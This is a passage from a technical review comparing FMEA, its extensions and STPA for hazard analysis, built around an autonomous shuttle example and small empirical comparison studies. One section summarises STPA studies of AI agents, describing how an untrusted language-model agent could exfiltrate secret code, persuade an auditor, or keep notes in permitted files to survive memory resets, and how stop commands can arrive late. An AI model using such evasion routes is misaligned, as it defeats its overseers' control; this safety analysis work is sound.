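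A related method, failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), also counts how often built-in checks catch each failure. It produces the safety metrics that ISO 26262 requires for electronic hardware, including one for hidden faults. VDA notes that software has no standard failure probabilities, so analysts have to rely on assumptions. Walker and colleagues similarly limit their probability calculations to hardware.

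### Order and timing

Walker and colleagues extended HiP-HOPS to also cover the order of failures, adding logical operators for one failure happening before another or at the same time. In one example, a faulty switch for a backup component makes the system lose its output only if the switch fails before the main component or at the same time.

They also analysed a simplified car with electronic brakes, in which the wheels on the left side lock:

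| Order in which the left wheels lock | Effect, according to Walker and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Front, then rear | Relatively critical, because the car may veer into oncoming traffic |
| Both at once | Very critical, because the sudden turning force surprises the driver |
| Rear, then front | Limited, because one rear wheel still has traction |

A traditional worksheet would cover each wheel locking on its own and a shared electrical fault that locks them all, but not these sequences. However, the operators record only the order of failures, so the table does not distinguish a gap of half a second from one of two months.

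FMEA-MSR is the 2019 AIAG & VDA handbook's variant of FMEA for monitoring and system response. The team starts with the design FMEA, the safety goals, and a description of how the vehicle detects failures and reacts to them. It then rates how often each failure occurs in use and how well the vehicle monitors it. If the vehicle's response works, the severity may fall.

For the shuttle's planner, the failure mode is "no new path in time" and the response is a controlled stop after 0.3 seconds. At 25 kilometres per hour, the shuttle travels about two metres before it starts to brake, so the analyst has to check that two metres is short enough. The analyst also has to check the response itself, since the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while carrying out its designed response to a collision. VDA rates the method as requiring high effort and expertise. The method is also useful only for failures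 that a monitor can detect reliably, and reliably detecting a missed pedestrian is difficult.

Functional failure identification and propagation (FFIP) goes further and simulates how failures spread. Shefa and Topcu (2025) describe the procedure in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*:

1. The analysts map each function to the components that perform it, and draw the flows of energy, material and signals between them.
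2. They define the normal and faulty states of each component and how it behaves in each state.
3. They write rules that classify each function as healthy, degraded, lost, or unable to act because nothing is reaching it.
4. A program simulates faults and reports the state of every function as the effects spread.

Unlike FMEA, the basic version of FFIP does not rate the severity or likelihood of failures, so it does not rank them. Early versions also traced failures only through connections that designers intended. Later research added unintended connections, for example when an electrical substation shuts down and the extra load makes its neighbours fail. Shuttles waiting for the same operators affect each other in a similar way without being directly connected.

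Shefa and Topcu credit FFIP, but not FMEA, with identifying emergent behaviour and the effects of multiple failures. They also consider FFIP less subjective than FMEA. However, they reviewed published work and did not apply the methods to the same system. Analysts using FFIP still have to decide what counts as "degraded" and include the queue of help requests in the model.

### Generating the table from a system model

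A worksheet written by hand goes out of date when the design changes. Generating it from the engineers' own model of the system makes it easier to update. Shefa and Topcu describe four ways to connect FMEA with such models:

- a program converts the system model into a language for describing failures, such as AltaRica, and simulates it to produce the table;
- a custom program extracts information from the model and drafts a table, which safety engineers then correct;
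- engineers use a standard add-on to store failure modes, effects and scores beside the parts in the model;
- engineers draw the failures into the model's diagrams by hand, which produces no table.

They rate the first and third as needing no human supervision to generate results, but conclude that all four still require significant human effort, such as checking that a conversion has not lost information.

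Some tools use a model checker, a program that systematically explores the states a model can reach. *Model-based analysis support for dependable complex systems in CHESS* (2020) describes one that adds faults from a library to a model of normal behaviour and generates the FMEA from the result. *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (2023) says that few engineers use such methods, mainly because practical tools are scarce. The amount of computation required also often limits these methods to a small part of a system and a fixed set of faults.

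A simulation that uses a fixed library of faults will not include a badly labelled training set unless someone adds one. *Verification of Component Fault Trees Using Error Effect Simulations* (2021) concludes that simulation with inserted faults cannot replace FMEA or fault trees, and instead describes an approach that simulates the faults listed in an FMEA.

### Variants for ML components

Rick Salay and colleagues introduced classification FMEA (CFMEA) in 2019. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models. An analyst could start by treating each way of mistaking one class for another as a failure mode. A classifier with four classes, such as pedestrian, bicycle, vehicle and "other", would have 12. Classifying a pedestrian as "other" would have been a high-risk failure mode for the Uber SUV,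 whose software treated "other" objects as stationary.

A list of confusions between classes does not cover cases where the assigned class keeps changing, which was the larger problem in the Tempe crash. *The missing link*, by Salay and others, addresses errors over time with a safety case that connects single-frame errors to dangerous sequences.

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted a different method, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. HAZOP comes from the chemical industry, where a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process to identify ways it could deviate from its design. Their version, HILLS, applies guide words at three levels, and they tried it on an underwater robot that has to find its dock.

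| Level | What the team examines | Example from the robot |
|---|---|---|
| System | Hardware, users and data flows | No data from the camera to the classifier makes the robot's path erratic; an acoustic guidance system can stand in |
| ML life cycle | Data collection, labelling, training settings and deployment | Wrong labels lower the classifier's accuracy; the team checks the labels |
| Inside the model | Layers or blocks of layers | Unsuitable settings in a layer discard image information; the team chooses a better type of layer |

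HILLS also adds guide words, including "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered. Its life-cycle level could help the shuttle's team notice that people labelled the lidar data from camera images, if the team asked where the labels came from. The innermost level helps less in judging danger, because "wrong outputs" does not specify which pedestrians the detector will miss.

Linking the levels was harder. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words, but acknowledge that experts may choose different words for the same cause. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and their probabilities, but the numbers in it are only illustrative, and they leave its practical use as an open problem. They do not report whether HILLS finds more hazards than another method.

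*Introducing The ML FMEA*, from the driverless-truck developer Torc, applies process FMEA, the version used for manufacturing, to an eleven-step pipeline for developing ML models, which begins with requests for data. Such an analysis can find causes of errors that several models share, but determining how those errors affect a vehicle requires a separate analysis.

### What each extension covers

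The entries below assume that a competent team applies each extension to the shuttle and its fleet.

| Extension | No failed part | Mismatched assumptions | Errors over time and feedback | Correlated errors | Many vehicles or agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface matrix and DRBFM | Some conflicts between parts | Yes, if both sides' figures exist | Can reveal a loop, but not how it develops | Shared power or data sources | Only if the grid includes them |
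| Questions about human–AI exchanges | Misuse of a correct output | Yes | Unstable outputs | No | No |
| Simulated faults and selected pairs | Only if someone checks the run without faults | If the model includes both sides | Yes, within the model | If the selection keeps the pair | If the model covers the fleet |
| HiP-HOPS tables | No | No | Order, but not duration | Shared causes in the model | No |
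| FMEA-MSR | No | No | Lasting failures that a monitor detects | No | No |
| FFIP | No | If the model includes both sides | Yes, within the model | Several faults together, without their likelihood | If the model includes what they share |
| CFMEA and HILLS | No | Some data flows | No | Shared labelling errors, with HILLS | No |

The first column is the weakest because nearly all of these methods start with a fault. Simulation can find a hazard that involves no failed part, because it begins with a run in which everything works. If a child steps out from behind a van in that run, the shuttle hits her with no fault inserted. But a program that looks only for differences between the normal run and the faulty ones would not report the collision, because it happens in all of them.

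### Whether the result is still FMEA

An extension can reasonably count as FMEA if it starts with a failure and works out the effects. Interface rows, FMEA-MSR and selected pairs all do this. So does Bombarda and colleagues' simulation, in which the engineer chooses the fault and a program works out the effect. In the notation *H*(*F*, *s*, *h*), the analyst chooses the set of failures *F* first, and the program tries more situations and histories than a person could. FFIP is a borderline case. It also starts from faults, but its results come from a model of the whole system and need not end up in a worksheet.

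HiP-HOPS works top-down but presents its results as an FMEA table, the usual format for a bottom-up analysis. Walker and colleagues call the underlying analysis deductive and say this is why it can handle combinations of failures. The table is useful to anyone who needs an FMEA, but it is not evidence that reasoning upward from each failure would have found the same combinations.

Leveson's and Khlaaf's criticisms of FMEA are weaker for mismatched interfaces and errors that persist over time, because analysts can extend the method to cover many of these without changing its starting point. Their criticisms are stronger for hazards that arise without any part failing. A team that finds the child behind the van by simulating normal driving has used a scenario test, even if it records the result in an FMEA worksheet.

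## System-theoretic analysis of the same hazards

Most extensions of FMEA start from a fault, so they offer little help when a child steps out from behind a van and every part of the shuttle is working. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst first decides which harmful outcomes to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls the system and looks for commands that would be unsafe whether or not anything has broken. Nancy Leveson developed the method from her argument that safety differs from reliability. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a guide for engineers who use it on real projects.

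The four steps can be illustrated with a single decision by the shuttle's planner about when to request braking as the shuttle drives past a parked van at 18 kilometres per hour.

### Losses and hazards

The analyst first lists the losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable. For the shuttle, these include an injury to anyone in or near it and a delayed ambulance. The next task is to list the hazards that could lead to those losses:

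- H1: the shuttle is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a place where a person could be;
- H2: the shuttle brakes hard enough to make standing passengers fall, with no need to stop;
- H3: the shuttle stands still where it blocks other traffic.

The handbook defines a hazard as a state that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions. An analyst using STPA therefore has to suppose that a child is behind the van and about to step out, whereas an analyst filling in an FMEA worksheet traces a failure through whatever traffic comes to mind.

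Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. For H1, the shuttle must always be able to stop before reaching any place where a person could be. The shuttle takes half a second to start slowing and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so at a speed of *v* metres per second it needs *v*/2 + *v*²/10 metres to stop. Its speed limit is therefore about 15 kilometres per hour if a person could appear four metres ahead, and about 9 kilometres per hour if the distance is two metres.

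The result depends on how the analyst words the hazard. If H1 covered only people the shuttle has detected, the analysis would exclude the child at the first step.

### The control structure

The second step is to draw the controllers, the control actions each one can take, and the feedback each one receives.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Approve or refuse a way around an obstruction | Help request and images from the shuttle |
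| Planner | Request braking | Tracks based on both detectors; the shuttle's speed |
| Brake controller | Apply brake pressure | Measured pressure and deceleration |

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) divides a controller into a process model, which is its current picture of the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, which chooses actions based on that picture. In one example, a spacecraft's legs vibrated as they unfolded during a landing and produced a touchdown signal. The computer's process model then indicated that the craft was on the ground, so the computer switched off the thruster in mid-air and the craft crashed.

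The shuttle planner's process model is a list of tracks. The planner treats a stretch of road with no track on it as empty, even if a van is blocking the detectors' view of it.

The diagram can also reveal conflicts and gaps between controllers. For Uber's test vehicle in Tempe, it would have shown that two automatic systems could command the same brakes, and that no signal alerted the operator when the software was delaying braking.

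### Unsafe control actions

For each control action, the analyst considers four ways it could lead to a hazard. According to the handbook, these four cover every possibility.

| Type | Unsafe version of "request braking" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not request braking while a person is in the shuttle's path | H1 |
| Given wrongly | The planner requests a hard stop on an empty road | H2 |
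| Wrong time or order | The planner requests braking only after the child appears, when the shuttle can no longer stop for her | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The planner drops the request while a pedestrian is still on the crossing, or keeps the shuttle stopped in a junction | H1, H3 |

These types closely resemble the failure modes that an FMEA analyst gets by negating a function, but the two methods apply different standards. In the worksheet, a braking request is late if the planner takes longer than its requirement allows. The planner met its requirement beside the van because it requested a full stop as soon as it had a track of the child. In STPA, a request is late if it comes too late to prevent the hazard, as this one did.

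### Loss scenarios

Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe control action could happen and why a correct command might not take effect. Weak brake pressure can cause the second problem, so STPA also covers ordinary component failures.

The planner's request beside the van comes late because its process model treats hidden road as empty and it receives no feedback about which areas the detectors cannot see. The analyst can therefore require that the planner receive this feedback and slow down beside hidden areas.

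The same method explains the other unsafe actions. The planner may fail to request braking for the half-hidden woman at the bend because her position in its process model is 1.2 metres too far away. At the top of the hill, it may drop its request too soon because braking tilts the camera and the pedestrian disappears from the list. It may keep the shuttle stopped in a junction because 71 other shuttles are also waiting for an operator.

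| Kind of failure that FMEA tends to miss | Shuttle example | Where STPA brings it out | What the analyst must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failed part | Child behind the van | Hazards and unsafe control actions | Word the hazard to include people the shuttle has not detected |
| Mismatched assumptions | Woman placed 1.2 m too far away | Loss scenarios | Ask how wrong a reported position can be |
| Errors over time and feedback | Braking tilts the camera | Unsafe control actions (wrong duration), then loss scenarios | Include the effect of braking on the camera |
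| Correlated errors | Both detectors miss a person in a dark, wet coat | Loss scenarios, but only as two misses | Look for a cause that the misses share |
| Many vehicles or agents | Queue for operators in a power cut | Control structure | Draw the whole fleet |

STPA is most useful for hazards with no failed part, which the extensions of FMEA handle least well. For the other four kinds of hazard, the analyst can record the problem in STPA but still has to know something about the detectors, the vehicle or the fleet.

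### Applications to AI systems

Recent studies have applied STPA to systems built around language models. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed a language-model agent that runs experiments inside an AI company, has access to secret code, and may not be trustworthy. He considered the unauthorised loss of that code. He started from a published safety case sketch for the same scenario, which included automatic monitors, a human auditor and memory resets for the agent.

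Mylius drew the company's staff and software as a control structure, applied the four types to the control actions, and followed four of the unsafe ones through to loss scenarios:

| Unsafe control action | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Staff shut the agent down too late after it tries to send code out | Pressure to finish the research; security staff lack the authority to insist |
| A memory reset leaves some information behind | A software bug, and no check that the reset worked |
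| The auditor approves a malicious piece of work | The agent has a channel through which it can persuade the auditor |
| The agent saves notes in files and reads them after a reset | Each small change is in a permitted location, and the automated review does not look for a pattern |

The memory bug is an ordinary failure, and an FMEA row for the reset function would probably include it. The saved notes are more like the child behind the van, because information survives from one task to the next even when the reset works perfectly and the agent writes only to files it is allowed to use.

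Mylius concluded that the analysis made explicit several factors that would strengthen the safety case. But the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and he does not claim that only STPA could have found these factors. His study is evidence that going through the control actions in order finds factors missing from an informal list. He worked from a published scenario and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

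Finding the causes of an unsafe control action depends heavily on what the analyst thinks of, so Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, compiled a table of prompts for systems that contain AI. The prompts cover different parts of the control loop. A human controller may be slower than the AI system, or unwilling to switch it off because the organisation depends on it. The controller's process model may overestimate or underestimate what the system can do. Managers may relax a safeguard after a period without accidents, even though the absence of accidents was only luck.

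Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found that many of the prompts applied and that the table was straightforward to use. They did not compare it with another method or with an analysis done without prompts. They also covered only one simple control loop and left out interactions among agents, so the prompts would not help an analyst studying a fleet of them.

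Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied an AI coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Their diagram has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. In one unsafe control action, the safety team's command to stop the agent arrives after the agent has done harm. They suggest that the command may be late because the team recognises the problem but has to follow a slow approval procedure, or because the warning signal is stuck in a queue.

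In both cases the stop command works as designed, like the shuttle's brakes beside the van. Testing the model alone would not reveal the delay, because the delay comes from the company's procedures and monitoring. But Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not confirm that such delays happen in practice.

### What the analyst has to supply

An STPA is only as complete as its control diagram. If the shuttle's diagram shows the detectors sending data to the planner but not that braking moves the camera, the analyst has no reason to think of the pedestrian on the hill. A diagram of one shuttle and one operator leads the analyst to "the operator does not answer", a failure the FMEA worksheet already contains.

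Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, and argue that STPA at least records the analysts' judgements so that others can check them. In their study, a language model generated the candidate loss scenarios and a second instance of the model grouped them. They warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

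In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposed a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly because new practitioners could get stuck at that step and partly so that reviewers could find gaps in a finished set. Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis method, including STPA, that guarantees a complete list.

STPA also has no step for ranking hazards by risk. A 2023 guide from VTT, a Finnish research centre, covers prioritisation as an extension to the four steps. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for AI systems that learn by trial and error, describes STPA as a worst-case method, meaning an unlikely scenario stays on the list if it could lead to a loss.

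This matters when a requirement has drawbacks. On a street where someone could step out two metres ahead at any point, the constraint from H1 would hold the shuttle to about 9 kilometres per hour. A kilometre would take more than six minutes, compared with a little over three at 18 kilometres per hour. To decide whether to accept this or change the route, the team would need to know how often people step out and how badly a slow collision would hurt them, and STPA does not supply either figure.

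Mylius points out that analysts record which hazards each unsafe control action leads to, so a team can start with the actions behind its worst losses. This ranks scenarios by severity but not by likelihood. Carlucci and colleagues left their findings unranked because estimates based on public information would have seemed more precise than they were.

VDA (2025) recommends adding an FMEA when a team needs a risk priority number. Its other criticisms of STPA for software concern the work involved:

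- the team needs a detailed understanding of the system and a structured model of its control logic;
- analysts have to write and assess every safety measure by hand;
- the documentation takes much longer than with classical methods.

VDA rates the effort as medium to high, depending on the system's complexity and number of control paths. Mylius answers that a team can apply STPA gradually, and cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that, if found earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. The pilot shows that the effort can be worthwhile for a service with a record of incidents, though a small shuttle company might still struggle to spare two engineers.

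### Looking inside the model

The shuttle's diagram shows the camera detector as a single box. The analyst can write "the detector does not report a person who is there" and require a safeguard, but the diagram does not show which people the detector misses or why.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with ML components. None of the papers examined anything smaller than a whole component. According to the survey's table, 29 of the 31 covered only the system in operation, leaving out how developers had built the model. Faults in an ML component often originate in its data or training, so the paper proposes DeepSTPA, which extends the control diagram to include the stages of development, from data preparation to deployment, and the individual layers of the model.

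They applied DeepSTPA to an emergency braking system that learned when to brake by trial and error in simulation, guided by a score called a reward function. Ordinary STPA finds that the system may not give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA adds possible reasons:

- developers may have left a goal out of the reward function;
- developers may have chosen unsuitable training settings;
- a layer may process the image too coarsely and discard information.

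The first is useful because the team can compare the reward function with the list of hazards. The third, like the innermost level of HILLS, does not show which pedestrians the car will miss. Some of the resulting requirements, such as varying the training data more, are standard advice for training any model.

Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes, and ordinary STPA as partial. They rate the time, cost and complexity as high for DeepSTPA and low for ordinary STPA. They are rating their own method, and they give no count of hazards or hours. VDA's estimate of medium to high effort for ordinary STPA also suggests that "low" is an underestimate. A team would do better to reserve DeepSTPA for the few models whose errors could injure someone, and to start with the development stages.

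### Errors that two detectors share

Correlated errors are the hardest test for STPA because they are not visible in any single control loop. The analyst can still easily identify the outcome. If the planner does not brake for a person in a dark, wet coat, one loss scenario is that neither detector reported her. STPA does not assume single failures, so the analyst can record this scenario, which had no row in the shuttle's worksheet.

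But the four steps don't require the analyst to ask whether one cause could explain both misses. The planner receives one list of tracks, so the diagram may show the two detectors as a single source of feedback. Even if the diagram shows them separately, the analyst may attribute the camera's miss to low sun and the lidar's miss to something else, and assume that both would rarely happen together. The team made the same mistake when it multiplied the two miss rates.

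In a similar case, Carlucci and colleagues used both STPA and functional resonance analysis, which examines how ordinary variations in several activities can combine. Functional resonance analysis, not STPA, led them to the possibility that several safeguards could weaken together. The same company policies shape the engineers' work, the agent's permissions, code review and monitoring, and pressure for productivity pushes all four towards fewer checks. Their STPA diagram represented much of this as a single safety team. A more detailed diagram might have revealed the shared influence, so the difference between the methods may partly reflect how they drew the system.

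Engineers in the nuclear industry have changed STPA to deal with shared failures. Idaho National Laboratory developed a version called RESHA for digital systems that use several redundant channels, such as those that shut down a reactor. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) describes the main changes:

1. The analysts divide the control structure according to its redundancy, so that each duplicated channel appears separately.
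2. They identify the unsafe control actions and treat them as possible software failures.
3. They add these to a fault tree that also contains the hardware failures.
4. They group the components that a single cause could affect.

*A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) reports a trial on a reactor shutdown system. The analysts found 196 unsafe control actions, which produced 1,184,652 combinations of up to six failures that could cause the system to fail. From these they identified thirteen potential common-cause failures in the part of the system that protects the reactor. They had not yet added probabilities, and they noted that finding everything that could trigger such failures would take a multidisciplinary team.

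*Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) classifies common-cause failures by what the affected controllers share, such as a resource, a design or a location. The shuttle's analyst could use the same categories for the two detectors but would have to add one for difficult inputs.

| What the detectors share | Shuttle example | How to look for it |
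|---|---|---|
| Resource | One power converter and one clock | Trace both detectors' supplies on the wiring diagram |
| Design | Both learned from labels that people made using camera images | Draw how developers produced each model's training data, as in DeepSTPA |
| Location | Both sensors sit where one splash of mud could cover them | Inspect the vehicle |
| Difficult input | A person in a dark, wet coat at night | List the conditions that weaken one detector and test the other in each |

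The last row takes the most work because the shared cause is on the road and doesn't appear in any diagram of the shuttle. The analyst has to consider rain, darkness, clothing and posture, and the team then has to count joint misses on recorded drives. STPA can lead the team to ask for that count, but the loss scenario doesn't show how common joint misses are.

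## Studies that compare FMEA with other methods

Whether STPA finds hazards that FMEA misses depends partly on what analysts write down when they use each method. In a few small studies, researchers had people apply both methods to the same system and compared the results. The most careful of these studies found less difference than the theoretical arguments suggest.

### One collision avoidance system, two analysts

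Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. One of the researchers had already carried out the STPA for an earlier paper. A second, who had not reviewed those results, carried out the FMEA from the same documents. Neither had a time limit, and they roughly estimated that they spent about the same time.

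FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA produced 22. Thirteen hazards were on both lists, eight were found only by FMEA and nine only by STPA, making 30 distinct hazards in all. Each analyst put roughly 70 per cent of the hazards in the most serious categories. The researchers concluded that the methods gave similar results and complemented each other, since neither found everything.

The figure of 13 refers to entries in the FMEA worksheet. Two of STPA's hazards each matched two FMEA entries, so only 11 of STPA's 22 hazards had a match.

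The researchers also sorted the hazards into five types, and a hazard could belong to more than one. They published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Type of hazard | Found by STPA only (11) | Found by FMEA only (8) | Found by both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 (18%) | 0 | 3 (27%) |
| Software error | 8 (72%) | 5 (62%) | 8 (72%) |
| Component failure | 6 (54%) | 6 (75%) | 9 (81%) |
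| System error | 2 (18%) | 2 (25%) | 2 (18%) |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

STPA found five interaction hazards and FMEA found three. This is consistent with Leveson's criticism, but a difference of two hazards is weak evidence. Each method found six component failures that the other missed. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that FMEA found more, but component failures are a higher percentage of FMEA's unmatched hazards only because that list is shorter. Neither method found a human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

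STPA did better than FMEA at finding causes. Both analysts noted, for example, that the engine might keep pushing the car forward during automatic braking. The FMEA worksheet lists one cause, a software defect in recognising the car's state. The STPA table lists several, which are more useful to a designer: the brake controller's incomplete picture of the situation, a wrong collision assessment sent to it, a missing signal, or a late one. Sulaman and colleagues attribute the difference to STPA's prompts about how each command could be unsafe.

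### How much of the difference comes from the analysts

Three of the 11 hazards that only STPA found are forms of unwanted automatic braking, in which the false signal starts in the collision controller, the brake controller and the brake system respectively. An FMEA analyst should have found this failure mode by negating the function "brake when a collision is likely". Sulaman and colleagues even used false activation of the brakes as an example when they explained FMEA, but their published worksheet does not list it. The analyst seems to have overlooked it, so the omission is weak evidence of a limit in FMEA itself.

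The count also depends on what the researchers accepted as a match. They recorded an FMEA row in which the brake controller fails to operate the brakes as a hazard that STPA missed. They also recorded an STPA hazard in which the brake signal is missing because parts of the brake controller have failed as one that FMEA missed. Someone else might have counted these as the same hazard.

Some of FMEA's extra entries are harder to dismiss, including a slow operating system, an attacker posing as a sensor, and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which tied for the highest risk score in the worksheet. The FMEA covered the operating system because the analyst listed it as a part, but it was not among the 14 commands and signals that the STPA analyst examined.

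Because only one analyst used each method, readers cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had worked in software testing for about 25 years, while the STPA analyst was a doctoral student with at most five years' experience in the field. The student also drafted the list of matches and sorted all the hazards into types. The FMEA analyst reviewed both and added one match. The researchers acknowledge that the difference in experience could have affected the results.

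The study also barely tested hazards that arise when every part works and every signal is correct, where the two methods should differ most. Nearly every entry on both lists involves a part that fails or a signal that is missing, wrong or badly timed. Neither list has a case like the child behind the van, where the car is going too fast. The STPA analyst used an earlier two-step form of the method and derived the hazards from the commands. In the 2018 handbook's version, the analyst defines the hazards first, which might have brought up more cases of this kind.

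The overlap between the two lists allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed, by a method biologists use to count fish. FMEA found 11 of the 22 hazards that STPA found, or half. If the two searches were independent, FMEA should also have found about half of all hazards. It found 19, so the true total would be about 38. The two lists contain 30 distinct hazards, so both analysts would have missed about eight.

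The searches were probably not independent, since a hazard that is hard for one analyst to think of is likely to be hard for another. In that case, the two searches together missed more than eight hazards, just as two detectors with shared weaknesses miss more pedestrians than the team expects. Counting more loosely similar hazards as matches between the lists would lower the estimate. Either way, an analyst who switched from one method to the other would still have an incomplete list.

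### Twenty-one students and three systems

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, used groups to reduce the effect of differences between individual analysts. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used FTA, FMEA and STPA once, on three different systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft system that warns pilots about nearby planes. A strong group therefore contributed equally to the results of all three methods.

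The students had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to analyse a system. They had to write software safety requirements, such as a rule that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving. The researchers counted the requirements each method produced and the types these covered.

| Average over the three systems | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
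| Share of all types of requirement | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA produced about a third more requirements than FMEA but took about a quarter longer, so it produced only about 10 per cent more per minute of work. On average, the STPA groups used nearly all of the two hours allowed, so some may have run out of time.

The researchers called the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of a known set of correct answers that someone finds. Here the total was whatever the students reported, and the three shares add up to exactly 100 per cent. A requirement found by two methods but counted once in the total would push the sum above 100, so either the methods never found the same requirement, which is unlikely, or the total includes duplicates. The measure therefore shows how much each method produced, and a trivial requirement counts as much as one that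 would prevent a crash.

The comparison by type of requirement may have favoured STPA. The researchers sorted the requirements using two existing classifications, one from NASA and one from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. Leveson's describes the ways control can go wrong, which is what STPA prompts analysts to look for. FMEA still came close, with 60 per cent of the types against STPA's 70 per cent.

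The students also rated the methods on a five-point scale. They found FMEA the easiest method to learn and its tables the easiest to draw, but were less sure that it helped them identify the relevant software requirements. The paper's abstract reports no significant difference in how applicable the students found the three methods, but its results section reports that they rated STPA significantly more applicable than FMEA (p = 0.003).

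The balanced design and random groups make this the strongest test of the methods themselves, but the study is small. The averages for output come from nine group reports, three for each method. Only one group used STPA on the anti-lock brakes, so nobody can tell whether its result reflects the method, the system or how well that group worked that day. The participants were also beginners, and only five had any background in safety analysis. Two hours of training suits a method with a simple table better than one that requires a control diagram. However, an experienced FMEA team with lists of past failures to draw on might do much better than these students.

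Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did not tell the students what they expected to find, which should have reduced bias. But both also worked on XSTAMPP, a software tool for STPA, and one of the three people who piloted the experiment was a developer of STPA tools. These ties are a reason for people with no stake in either method to repeat the experiment, though they do not make the results wrong.

### Four methods for automatic emergency braking

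*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) examines a larger set of methods on automatic emergency braking, a system much like the one Sulaman and colleagues analysed. Besides FMEA and STPA, it covers HAZOP, which applies guide words to a design, and functional resonance analysis (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations can combine.

One study assessed how well four methods apply to automated vehicles using the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, which was developed to predict whether people will adopt a new information system. It also discusses the strengths of each method and the possibility of combining all four for a more systematic search. Sulaman and colleagues took their criteria from a similar model, rating how easy each step was and how much support the method gave the analyst.

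It is reasonable for a company to ask these questions before it trains its engineers, because a method that nobody uses prevents no accidents, but the answers don't show whether the method finds the hazards that matter. In Sulaman's study, the analyst who carried out each method also rated it, and both reported confidence in their results. Yet each missed at least eight hazards on the other's list, so an analyst's confidence is a poor guide to how complete an analysis is.

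### Counts with nothing to compare them with

Many papers on STPA report only how much it found. In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues applied STPA to a fully automated vehicle under development at Continental, a German car parts manufacturer. They identified 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios, and concluded that STPA is an effective and efficient way to derive safety constraints.

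The study that found 176 hazards with STPA did not include an FMEA of the same vehicle, so it does not show how many of those hazards an FMEA would have found, or whether an FMEA would have found others that STPA missed. When Sulaman and colleagues used both methods, they found 22 hazards with STPA and another eight only with FMEA.

The number 176 also depends on how the analysts divided up the hazards. One hazard is that the vehicle loses steering control because it receives a wrong torque value, and another is that the vehicle receives wrong data about its surroundings. If a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole vehicle, then loss of steering control is the hazard and the wrong torque value is one of its causes. An analyst who listed loss of steering control once, with all its causes underneath, would report far fewer hazards for the same vehicle, and the shuttle's STPA used only three.

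Abdulkhaleq and colleagues also argue, without relying on counts, that STPA covers unsafe interactions as well as the malfunctions that ISO 26262 considers. This shows that STPA can cover more, but not that engineers at Continental would find more by using it. The researchers planned a study with the company's safety engineers to examine the benefits and limits of their approach.

Other early studies compared STPA with existing analyses. In a review, Sulaman and colleagues describe how Ishimatsu and others applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft and reported that it found every cause in the existing fault tree and FMEA results, and others. Fleming and others applied STPA to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, where radar coverage is poor, and identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses of the procedure.

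These results favour STPA more clearly than those of any later comparison. But Leveson, who developed STPA, co-authored both studies, and Sulaman and colleagues point out that the method's own developers had carried out the earlier comparisons with bottom-up methods. Comparing a new analysis with a finished one also favours the new one, because the second team can study the first team's work and knows that people will judge its own by what it adds. When separate analysts worked from the same documents, STPA no longer found everything that FMEA did.

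*Research on Functional Safety Design for Passenger Vehicles Based on STPA* (Zhong et al., 2026) nevertheless starts from the view that FMEA and FTA are increasingly inadequate. This may well be true for hazards that involve no failure, for the reasons Leveson gives, but the experiments above support it only modestly.

### What ML practitioners thought of both methods

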